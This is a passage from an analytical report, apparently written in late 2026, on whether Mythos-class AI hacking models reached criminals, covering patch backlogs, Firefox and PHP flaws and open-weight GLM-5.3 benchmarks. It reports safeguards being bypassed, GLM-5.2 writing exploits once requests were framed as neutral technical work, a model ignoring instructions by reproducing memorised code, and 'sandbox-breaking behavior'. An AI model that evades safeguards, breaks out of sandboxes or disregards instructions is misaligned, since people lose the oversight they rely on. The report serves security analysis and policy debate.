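The success rate also rose quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the takeover in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second exercise, involving industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had got stuck in the office-network part of that exercise. As in the first exercise, the network had no defenders.

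### Who can use Mythos

At first, Anthropic gave the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software before similar models spread. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says more than 40 other organisations would also get access. The company offered up to $100 million in free use. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

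A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards meant to stop the public from using it for hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic also launched Mythos 5, a less restricted version for vetted defenders. On 12 June the US government, after discovering a way around Fable 5's safeguards, barred foreign nationals from using either model. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

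Access to Mythos has since widened. In August, *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) reported that business security teams could use it to scan for flaws, but a person had to review the results. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three levels of access. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* explains that the first covers defensive work such as analysing malware, and the second adds authorised test attacks. The third is for a few organisations that the US government helps to vet and that test systems such as power grids.

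Anthropic tested these access levels by giving Opus 5.5, one of its public models, ten multi-stage hacking challenges, five times each. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model completed 34 of the 50 attempts with second-level access and four with first-level access. For ordinary customers, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. A public model can therefore already do much of this work, and only its safeguards stop ordinary customers from using it that way.

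The newest version, Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) says it shares an underlying model with Fable 5.2, which anyone can use. When Fable 5.2 blocks a hacking request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's $25. Large companies that subscribe to Claude can also use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product without joining the verification programme.

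In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Carlini and colleagues had warned in April that a model may have memorized a published flaw, so this test is weaker evidence of an ability to find vulnerabilities than the discovery of new ones. Anthropic also cites an unnamed security company, which found that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found.

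### What the Firefox figures count

ThreatDown writes that suggestions of a publicity stunt "were quickly silenced" by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla shipped 423 fixes in April 2026, compared with 31 in April 2025. These were all security fixes, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains where they came from. It gives exact numbers for two of the groups and says the other 111 fixes split roughly into thirds:

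| How Mozilla learned of the flaw | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models | About 37 |
| Other methods, such as feeding the browser random input until it crashes | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos Preview therefore accounted for nearly three-quarters of the total. The comparison with April 2025 is fair and even slightly understates the increase, because Firefox averaged only 21.5 security fixes a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026).

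But the increase began before Mozilla had Mythos. Thurrott's *Mozilla Patched 423 Security Vulnerabilities in Firefox in April* reports 61 fixes in February and 76 in March, when Mozilla was already using Opus 4.6. Mozilla credits both the models and its improved methods for directing them, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. April's total includes flaws that had built up over many years, some of them 15 or 20 years old, and Mozilla cannot keep finding such flaws at the same rate forever.

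Of the 271 flaws fixed in Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Mozilla bases the rating on how the browser crashes and usually doesn't try to build an exploit, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone had a working attack. An attacker would normally have to combine several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of protection, and some of the 271 would help only someone who had already broken through the first layer.

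Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) described a debate in April over whether Anthropic was building hype for an ordinary improvement. The Firefox fixes are strong evidence that Mythos Preview's ability was real, because Mozilla had to repair each flaw and would gain little by exaggerating its own browser's weaknesses. They are weaker evidence that Mythos was better than rival models, because Mozilla did not publish a test of several models on the same code. The fixes also cannot show why Anthropic restricted access.

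The criticism continued after Mozilla published the figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published on 8 June, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He complained that Anthropic would not release the details needed to check its claims, though he gave no comparison of his own.

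Schneier was writing about finding flaws, while Anthropic was more worried about exploits. Anthropic's tests of 39 patches, published the same day, fit both positions, because Mythos Preview was only slightly better than Opus 4.8 at triggering flaws but much better at exploiting them. Withholding Mythos Preview could have been excellent publicity even if the model was a clear advance in exploit-writing.

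ThreatDown also quotes Mozilla's remark that the findings had given its team "vertigo". The remark comes from an optimistic article, *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. It argued that the number of flaws is finite and that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

### How more patches could make people less safe

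ThreatDown expects the opposite in the short term, at least for organisations that already struggle with updates. It reasons as follows:

1. Defenders use Mythos-class models and find many more flaws.
2. Software makers release many more patches.
3. Attackers work backwards from patches, so more patches mean more exploits.
4. Organisations can't install patches any faster than before, and they fall behind.
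5. Each flaw stays open for longer, so each exploit works for longer.

Suppose an IT team can install 100 patches a month and used to receive 100, but now receives 300. The backlog grows by 200 patches a month. If the team installs patches in the order they arrive, each month of this adds two months to the wait for a new patch. After six months the backlog is 1,200, and the team will need a year to reach a patch that arrives that day.

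The backlog would also remain after the flood of patches ended. If new patches fell back to 100 a month, the team could only just keep up with them, and the wait would stay at a year. If the team instead tripled its capacity to 300 a month while the flood continued, the backlog would stay at 1,200 patches, but the wait would fall to four months.

Sensible teams, however, first patch the flaws that attackers are most likely to use, and attackers have historically used only a small share of published flaws. If 15 of the 300 monthly patches fixed such flaws, the team could install those within days and have capacity for 85 others. The backlog would still reach 1,200, but few of those patches would fix dangerous flaws. Automatic updates would shrink the backlog, since browsers and many other programs can install their own patches.

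This reply is mostly right, but it depends on the team picking the correct 15. Microsoft's rating was wrong for at least one of the Windows flaws in Anthropic's June tests. If models make exploits easy to produce, attackers can also try flaws they would once have ignored, and records of which flaws were exploited in the past will be a less reliable guide.

ThreatDown also treats every fix as a separate job for the customer, which the Firefox case contradicts. Mozilla put 316 internally discovered fixes into Firefox 150, and users got them all by installing one update. More fixes can therefore give attackers many more changes to study without adding nearly as much work for defenders, as long as software makers bundle the fixes and customers install the bundles promptly.

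### Counting flaws and patches

In October Anthropic said that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software had found about 5,500 more by October. CNA reports that more than 33,000 of the total, about a quarter, were critical or high in severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times greater, but it extrapolated that figure from a survey of some of its partners.

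Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that just over 9,300 patches had been released by early October, covering about 7% of the flaws. That share is probably too low, because fewer than half of the organisations said how many flaws they had patched, according to ETV Bharat. The partners' figures also come from 33 reports that classified flaws in different ways.

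Patching already lagged behind reporting in May. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the company's count for open-source software, which was 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects and 97 that it knew had been patched. That is about 6% of the reported flaws, a fairer comparison than the one in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*, which compares the 97 patches with more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic says its partners found those 10,000 in scans of their own code.

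Timing partly explains the lack of patches, which Schneier found "weird". In its May update, Anthropic describes the industry's convention of giving a software maker 90 days before a new flaw becomes public, and Glasswing was only 45 days old at that point. Many open-source projects also depend on volunteers and can't put 100 people on the task as Mozilla did.

Judging by these numbers, the first bottleneck appears to be at the software makers, a stage that ThreatDown leaves out of its argument. Customers' backlogs can grow only as fast as makers write patches. Some of the 129,000 flaws will never lead to a patch for anyone else to install, because a bank or a cloud company can repair its own systems. But a delay at the makers creates a different danger, because the flaws remain open and an attacker with a similar model could find them independently.

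Google's figures give a better idea of what reaches customers. Google found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities nearly doubled between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security. That is far short of the "ten times the fixes" that ThreatDown mentions. If patches rose at the same rate as disclosures, a team that could just keep up with 100 a month in January would have a backlog of roughly 400 by the end of August, or four months' work. This again assumes that the team installed every patch in order, one at a time.

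The first two steps of ThreatDown's argument have come true to a considerable extent. The last two remain plausible but unmeasured, because neither Google's count nor Anthropic's measures how long organisations take to install patches. The jump in zero-day exploits to 22 in August doesn't measure them either, since no patch exists when a zero-day attack begins and a team with no backlog would be just as exposed.

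The number of security patches may eventually fall. Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, once developers use them to remove flaws before releasing software, but they warn that the transition may be "tumultuous". The evidence from Firefox is mixed so far. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Help Net Security in November that each round with a new Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures, so the browser still had many flaws to find after months of AI scanning.

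### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that several groups using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The flaws could let an attacker take control of a website's server. PHP's security team rated both 9.2 out of 10 for severity. It warned users to prepare for a patch on 21 October at 14:00 UTC and kept the details secret until then.

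The secrecy failed. The fix became available more than six hours early, and Dan Lorenc, whose company had helped test it, apologised for deciding to ship corrected versions ahead of schedule. Amazon later reported that attackers had been using the flaw since 17 October, four days before the planned release. They may have found it themselves with AI or heard about it from someone who knew.

Lorenc's account makes the first explanation quite plausible. His team learned on a Friday that something was wrong with PHP. That night, before anyone had told them the details, they found the same flaw by giving a frontier model a very simple request. ThreatDown worries about attackers who study a patch, but this capable team needed only the news that a flaw existed. Advance warnings that help administrators prepare may now be almost as useful to attackers.

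Some website operators took precautions before the patch arrived. The discussion site 4chan stopped accepting posts, and the forum Something Awful shut down until the patch was available. The Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, also went offline. Its staff used Claude to write fixes for their older versions of PHP, tested them with simulated attacks and had the site running again within a day.

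Administrators knew which patch mattered and put it ahead of everything else, which is consistent with the reply about ranking and unlike the slow-moving queue in ThreatDown's argument. The US National Security Agency advised organisations that could not update at once to take their systems offline. But ranking patches could not protect anyone attacked between 17 October and the release of the patch.

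Old software was the more lasting problem. One analysis of 7.2 million PHP websites, which Mowshowitz quotes, found that 46.1% of those that revealed their PHP version were running an unsupported one. PHP's developers made minimal fixes for three of the unsupported versions, but owners of sites running anything older had to upgrade, write their own fix or remain exposed. A larger IT team would not have helped them much, because there was no patch to install.

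Security researchers also had to check each of the hundreds of non-working PHP exploits, according to Help Net Security. AI created this extra work, which takes time from the same people who rank and install the patches, and ThreatDown leaves it out of its argument.

More such weeks are likely. OpenAI said it had found several significant flaws, including the PHP ones, and was working to fix them. It expected similar discoveries to increase sharply in the coming months.

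### Faster patching and its limits

ThreatDown's advice to "patch like the clock is running" has independent support. AISI lists regular security updates first in its own recommendations, followed by access controls, secure settings and thorough logging.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that Oracle, whose databases many large companies use, has already moved to monthly patches for critical flaws. Anthropic wants customers to spend less time testing patches before they install them. Shorter testing is riskier for a hospital's records system or a factory's control computer, which a faulty patch could stop, than for a browser on an office laptop, where a bad update inconveniences one person.

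For those systems, an organisation can update a few machines first and the others a day later if nothing breaks. It can also make a flaw less useful to an attacker by requiring two-factor authentication and keeping important systems off the open internet. These measures still help when the attack comes before the patch, as it did with PHP.

Organisations also need to prepare for the October flaws in ways that no patching tool can handle alone. To follow the National Security Agency's advice to patch or disconnect, an organisation has to know which of its systems run PHP, which versions they use, and which systems it could do without for a day.

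## The six-month forecast against events since July 2026

ThreatDown attaches a deadline to its patching advice. It says Mythos-class models are "likely" to be on sale to criminals by late January 2027, and elsewhere that they "could" be by the end of December 2026. As of early December 2026, neither date has passed, but enough has happened to judge much of the forecast.

### The wording and its basis

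ThreatDown hedges its forecast least where readers are most likely to see it. Beside the executive summary, it prints a large figure for the months "until Mythos-class AI reaches criminal markets", without the word "likely". In a summary on its news page, it hedges again, with "approximately six months".

The only dated estimate ThreatDown cites is from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in early May expected comparable Chinese models within 6 to 12 months. Underhill missed that Amodei was estimating when Chinese developers would catch up, while ThreatDown was forecasting what criminals would be able to buy.

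The two events are connected because a criminal can use a downloadable model the day its developer publishes it, without going through a marketplace. ThreatDown does not explain why it chose the early part of Amodei's range, or say whether it expected the criminals' model to be Chinese, stolen or a frontier model with its safeguards bypassed.

The Five Eyes governments' June warning had a similar time frame and also described an existing threat. Science News' *How big a cybersecurity threat are the latest AI models, really?* quotes their statement that "adversaries are already using AI to move faster and more effectively." The governments' warning is broader than ThreatDown's and almost impossible to prove wrong, since any increase in AI-assisted attacks would confirm it. ThreatDown named a product, a place and a date, which makes its forecast easier to prove wrong but more useful for planning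 a budget.

The US government had already acted on similar worries. An executive order of 2 June told the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of frontier models' hacking ability, and set up a way for the government to examine the most capable models early. Such an order gives Washington some influence over American developers but very little over the Beijing company whose model has since tested the forecast.

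### Four thresholds

A marketplace is only one stage between a capable model and a damaged victim. Four things need separate evidence:

- **Ability:** a model that anyone can download finds and exploits flaws about as well as Mythos Preview.
- **Sale:** criminals can buy the use of such a model.
- **Use:** criminals attack real targets with it.
- **Harm:** the attacks do serious damage that weaker models would not have done.

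ThreatDown's forecast is about the sale of models. Its readers have more reason to worry about models being used and causing harm, which could happen without a sale if the models are free.

### Open models before August

When ThreatDown published its report, the best downloadable models were clearly behind Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute measured the gap in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, ranging in difficulty from the level of a technically minded beginner to that of someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

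The gap was wider on longer attacks. In the 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Over ten runs it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the longer exercise weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

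Adding 4 to 7 months to 7 April, when Mythos Preview was announced, gives a period from early August to early November, before either of ThreatDown's deadlines. AISI did not make this calculation, and warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

That caution was justified. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend. In May, it had found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in general ability. If Mythos Preview was an exception to the hacking trend, a developer could close that four-month gap and still be well behind on hacking.

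The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a public test that uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a faulty version of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns points for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points and Mythos Preview earned 57%.

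### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, less than four weeks after ThreatDown's report. The company trained it to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, said it had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking. Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so capable that the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested safety controls and gave selected security partners early access.

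The delay was short because Z.ai never intended to keep the model restricted. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights of the 320-billion-parameter model under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. Z.ai presented the release as a gift to defenders, offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and said its models had already found more than 2,400, including some in Linux. It acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights.

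Z.ai published ExploitBench scores with the announcement. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives 54% for GLM-5.3 and 78% for Mythos 5. CAISI's scores include one for Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which CAISI tested after GLM-5.2:

| Model | Who can use it | Score in CAISI's tests | Score in Z.ai's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
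| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, by download | 21% | – |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, by download | 32% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The public, through Anthropic | 38% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | The public, through OpenAI | 41% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | Anyone, by download | – | 54% |
| Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | 57% | – |
| Mythos 5 | Vetted defenders | – | 78% |

No model has a score in both of the last two columns, so the three-point gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview may only reflect different test conditions. But the improvement over GLM-5.2 is too large to explain that way, and Japan's AI safety institute found one of similar size. The institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

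The most direct comparison comes from Anthropic, which tested both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview itself. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote of models that, like Mythos Preview, could build a complete exploit by themselves: "But those models have now arrived." On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

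Those are success rates of 12% and 14%, and a difference of six in 410 could easily be chance. A second, private Anthropic benchmark tested whether models could take control of a program's execution in 100 tasks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, while Kimi K3 and a small DeepSeek model succeeded in none. The results separate GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview from the rest, but the two had too few successes to be ranked against each other.

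Anthropic also looked for flaws that nobody had reported. In one session with human researchers, GLM-5.3 found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a visitor's computer. The researchers found others in wireless and graphics drivers and in network equipment. In a separate test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. In June, Mythos Preview's Windows exploits had cost about $2,000 each, though Windows was a different and probably harder target.

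Z.ai's safeguards did little to limit any of this. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

### Why the tests disagree about Mythos

Another tester, the AI security company Irregular, was less impressed with GLM-5.3. It ran 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, move between machines and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once and refused none. Irregular had not seen an open model do better. But according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the two sets were not identical.

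Much of the disagreement comes from comparing GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, from April. Z.ai's 78% is for Mythos 5, from June, and GPT-6 Astra is newer still. NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind the leading American systems. That is nearly consistent with Anthropic's near-tie, since GLM-5.3 appeared four months and a week after Mythos Preview. A model can match Mythos Preview and still be far behind the newest models.

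The tests also measure different skills. ExploitBench gives the model a flaw and its patch, so it tests only exploit-writing. CyberGym, another benchmark, tests whether a model can find known flaws, and Z.ai reported scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5. Irregular tested whole attacks on a network, and had first seen comparable progress on its scenarios in GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 is thus roughly level with Anthropic's best model at finding known flaws, four months behind at writing exploits, and probably further behind on long attacks. AISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2, which did better on short tasks than on the simulated network.

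Even tests of the same skill can produce different scores. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so Mythos Preview scores 57% in CAISI's version. The same model scored 14% when Anthropic counted only finished exploits. An attacker usually needs a finished exploit, but the 14% score is less reassuring if another attempt costs only a few dollars.

Irregular's results may exaggerate GLM-5.3's ability to find unknown flaws, because the model could draw on its memory of the correct code. Irregular hid flaws in open-source code that GLM-5.3 had probably read during training, then asked the model to find them. A model that remembers the original can spot an altered line without understanding why it is dangerous, but an unknown flaw has no correct version to remember. Irregular found that remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs its researchers examined. GLM-5.3 repeatedly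 reproduced such code even when told not to. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, however, so this does not necessarily widen the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos.

The testers' interests also matter. Anthropic sells access to closed models and gains if governments distrust open ones. But it also admitted that a free model could do much of what it had restricted its own model to prevent, which doesn't help it sell an expensive product. Z.ai gains from looking strong, yet its announcement put GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits. CAISI doesn't sell models, but it belongs to a government that competes with China. According to Fasano and colleagues, it published its assessment on 17 September and, in agreement with Irregular, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking.

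Mythos may also never have been in a class of its own. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter in June against the US order that had taken Anthropic's models offline. He told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs but not an "unbeatable cyber God", and that its real strength was writing working exploits. If he is right, exploit-writing is the fairest test of whether another model is Mythos-class. It is also where GLM-5.3 came closest to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's direct comparison.

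By that standard, a downloadable model reached the ability threshold at the end of August. ThreatDown's definition is stricter and requires zero-days in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic's session with GLM-5.3 did not meet that definition, because it covered one browser and several kinds of driver and device. Amodei had estimated 6 to 12 months, but Z.ai published the weights less than four months after his estimate.

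### Whether criminals can buy one

ThreatDown expected criminals to get Mythos-class AI from sellers. About five and a half weeks after the report, GLM-5.3 became available for free, and a criminal with the right hardware could legally download it and run it without an account. Access therefore came sooner than ThreatDown forecast, even if no criminal marketplace ever lists the model.

Hardware is an obstacle for some users. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a 320-billion-parameter model needs about 160 gigabytes of memory, ten times what the model behind the LAMEHUG malware needs. That is too much for a gaming computer. Tom's Hardware says the enormous computing power required limits private use of an altered copy.

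But criminals can rent powerful machines by the hour, or pay Z.ai for each request. The $20.40 exploit suggests the cost of a single job would deter few of them. Renting brings back the risk of being watched or cut off, so a criminal middleman could find customers by running GLM-5.3, removing its refusals and selling anonymous access.

There is little public evidence of such an offer. Most studies of criminal markets were published before GLM-5.3 was released. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that underground marketplaces sold models with their safeguards bypassed, custom models and AI-powered hacking services. In June, Sophos collected advertisements that included AI-made profile pictures and conversation for romance fraud, but it had not checked whether the advertised tools worked. Rapid7's survey is also from June. None of the three could have reported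 GLM-5.3 on sale, and none describes a product that matched Mythos Preview.

The main model ThreatDown found at Kriminal in August was an older Grok. The site's operators might be able to add GLM-5.3 in an afternoon, but an outsider would find it harder to confirm that they had, since a seller could just as easily put that name on a weaker model. Proving ThreatDown's literal forecast would take both an advertisement and a test of what customers received.

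Criminals could also steal a vetted defender's credentials, which might give access to less restricted models. Reselling those credentials would match the forecast's wording more closely than a free download would. Reselling an ordinary customer's account would not match it, because the public model's safeguards would still apply.

The sale of a Mythos-class model to criminals is therefore plausible but undemonstrated as of early December. ThreatDown may still be right by its deadline. If no seller appears, it could be because criminals have little need for such a model, which would not reassure the companies ThreatDown was warning.

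### Which models attackers choose

In real attacks, investigators have mostly named models other than Mythos and GLM-5.3. DeepSeek's models were the most common choice with ARTEX, and also powered the PaperCut campaign and the agent that Unit 42 observed.

Price probably explains much of this. Using developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make nearly 40 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than GLM-5.2 in that exercise. A weaker model is a poor choice for attacking a single well-defended target, but a sensible one for attacking thousands of neglected servers with known flaws.

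DeepSeek also put up little resistance in AISI's tests, where it occasionally refused a task but complied when asked again. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a criminal purpose, but it never refused to develop an exploit when the task was presented as ordinary technical work. Criminals who describe their work in neutral terms would seldom have met a refusal from either model.

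Attackers may also have little reason to change. According to Axios' July article, high costs, restricted access and the lack of any incentive to change tactics had kept criminals from adopting AI. All three barriers were starting to fall, but an extortionist who gets in with stolen passwords gains nothing from a browser zero-day. The first criminals to want a Mythos-class model would probably be those whose usual methods had stopped working or who attack well-defended targets.

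Attackers were already using open-source AI agents before GLM-5.3's weights came out. In August, researchers at the company Dream found that such agents had been used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. Like ARTEX, these agents can connect to a closed model, so the attackers may not have used an open-weight one. The case shows that attackers were willing to assemble such systems themselves, as they would have to with GLM-5.3.

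Investigators could easily miss the use of GLM-5.3 because, as with other downloaded models, its developer does not see the requests. Two or three months is also a short time for an attacker to plan an intrusion, a victim to discover it and an investigator to identify the model.

So criminals and state hackers use cheap open models in successful attacks, but the evidence does not yet establish that they use one as capable as Mythos Preview. Surprisingly, a cheaper and much weaker model was enough to compromise hundreds of organisations, even though ThreatDown treated Mythos-class AI as the beginning of the serious danger.

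### Lambert's argument about harm

In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He quoted and reconsidered that passage on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026).

In his original argument, Lambert treated GLM-5.3 as a natural experiment. He thought opponents of open weights had predicted that models this capable would cripple computer systems in a way nobody had seen before. GLM-5.3 had reached that level, its weights had been public for more than a month, and little seemed to have changed. Lambert expected more security incidents and agreed that a leak of Mythos would have been bad. But he thought the leak would have looked like "an acceleration" of existing crime, rather than a sudden jump in danger.

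A run of critical flaws followed, which some people called Black October. It included flaws in PHP and in GitLab, a service programmers use to store and build code. On 25 October, in the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong and why security experts discussed the events so differently from AI experts.

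Five days later Lambert wrote that he largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it". He doubted that "fine" was the right word for what he now called a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He thought technology companies were working extra hard to protect people, but that events had not reached the point where public infrastructure was failing. He said he was not a security expert.

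Some readers had objected that nobody serious predicted a true disaster. Lambert answered with quotations from April. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic had written that the consequences "could be severe" if such abilities spread. Zvi Mowshowitz had expected "chaos", with attackers having zero-days for nearly all software. Lambert considered Mowshowitz's prediction the most reasonable, but replied that the chaos had so far been confined to people who run large digital products.

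Only Wiblin clearly predicted disaster. Anthropic wrote "could", which a quiet month does not refute. All three were discussing April, when almost none of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were fixed. Criminals got GLM-5.3 almost five months later. By then, Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox, and many other organisations had spent the summer searching their own code with Mythos. GLM-5.3 is therefore a poor test of what would have happened if criminals had received such a model before defenders did. Defenders had only a partial head start, because most of the flaws they found still had no known patch, but this weakens Lambert's claim about April more than his claim about the autumn.

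### The Firefox experiment

Lambert's best example can be read either way. He describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities and combine them into a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox, with no further click. Lambert thinks this shows how many things have to go right for an attacker, who still needs to set up the site and get people to open it.

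That is true, but getting people to open a page is one of the easier parts of cybercrime. Criminals do it every day with deceptive emails, and sometimes by hacking a site people already trust. The experiment also went further than Anthropic's June tests, which covered only the JavaScript component, because an exploit that takes a visitor's files has presumably got past the layer that isolates web pages. The experiment and Anthropic's browser exploit are together the strongest evidence that a free model can produce something a criminal would pay for.

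The threat has limits. Epoch's researchers knew what they were trying to build, and Firefox can install a patch without waiting for an IT department. A site like this would catch many people on its first day and, if Mozilla learned of the flaw, fewer each week after that. The danger is greatest when an attacker uses it quietly against a few chosen people, since Mozilla might not hear of the flaw for months.

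### Harm by early December

October's flaws are weaker evidence against Lambert than they first appear, because groups using a closed OpenAI model found the critical PHP flaws and nobody has established that the attackers relied on an open one. Lambert also mentions the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance but sensibly gives it little weight, since thieves had been robbing such exchanges for years.

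He is less convincing when he treats a report that emergency security teams were under strain as a sign that the system was working. Teams that were barely coping in October may not cope with a worse month. That month's damage also extended beyond digital businesses. Cyberattacks disabled refrigeration in French supermarkets, though most of that equipment was so outdated that the attackers may not have needed an especially capable model.

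OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned, three days after GLM-5.3's announcement, about open models whose hacking skills are close to those of the best models available. Mowshowitz had argued in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* in July that a law cannot both let developers publish any open model they like and prevent catastrophic attacks. These critics' concerns do not depend on what happened in September, because published weights stay available, criminals can learn to use them better, and new models keep arriving. Kimi K3.1 Pro was out by late October and had a mixed reception despite its high benchmark scores.

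Lambert replies that open models also provide balance, and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its own break-in is a good example. Defenders can use a free model to search their code, and they know their own systems better than an intruder does. But the benefit goes mostly to organisations with people who can act on the results, so a water utility with one IT employee gets much less use out of the same model than a criminal gang does.

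By early December, AI-assisted attacks had seriously harmed hundreds of organisations, but public evidence does not link that harm to criminals having a Mythos-class model. The catastrophe Wiblin feared has not happened, and the autumn is better described as an acceleration. Lambert was right about the first three months of GLM-5.3. His claim about an April release has not yet been tested, and the weights will still be available to criminals when ThreatDown's deadline passes in January.

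## Speed, skill and volume across all attacks

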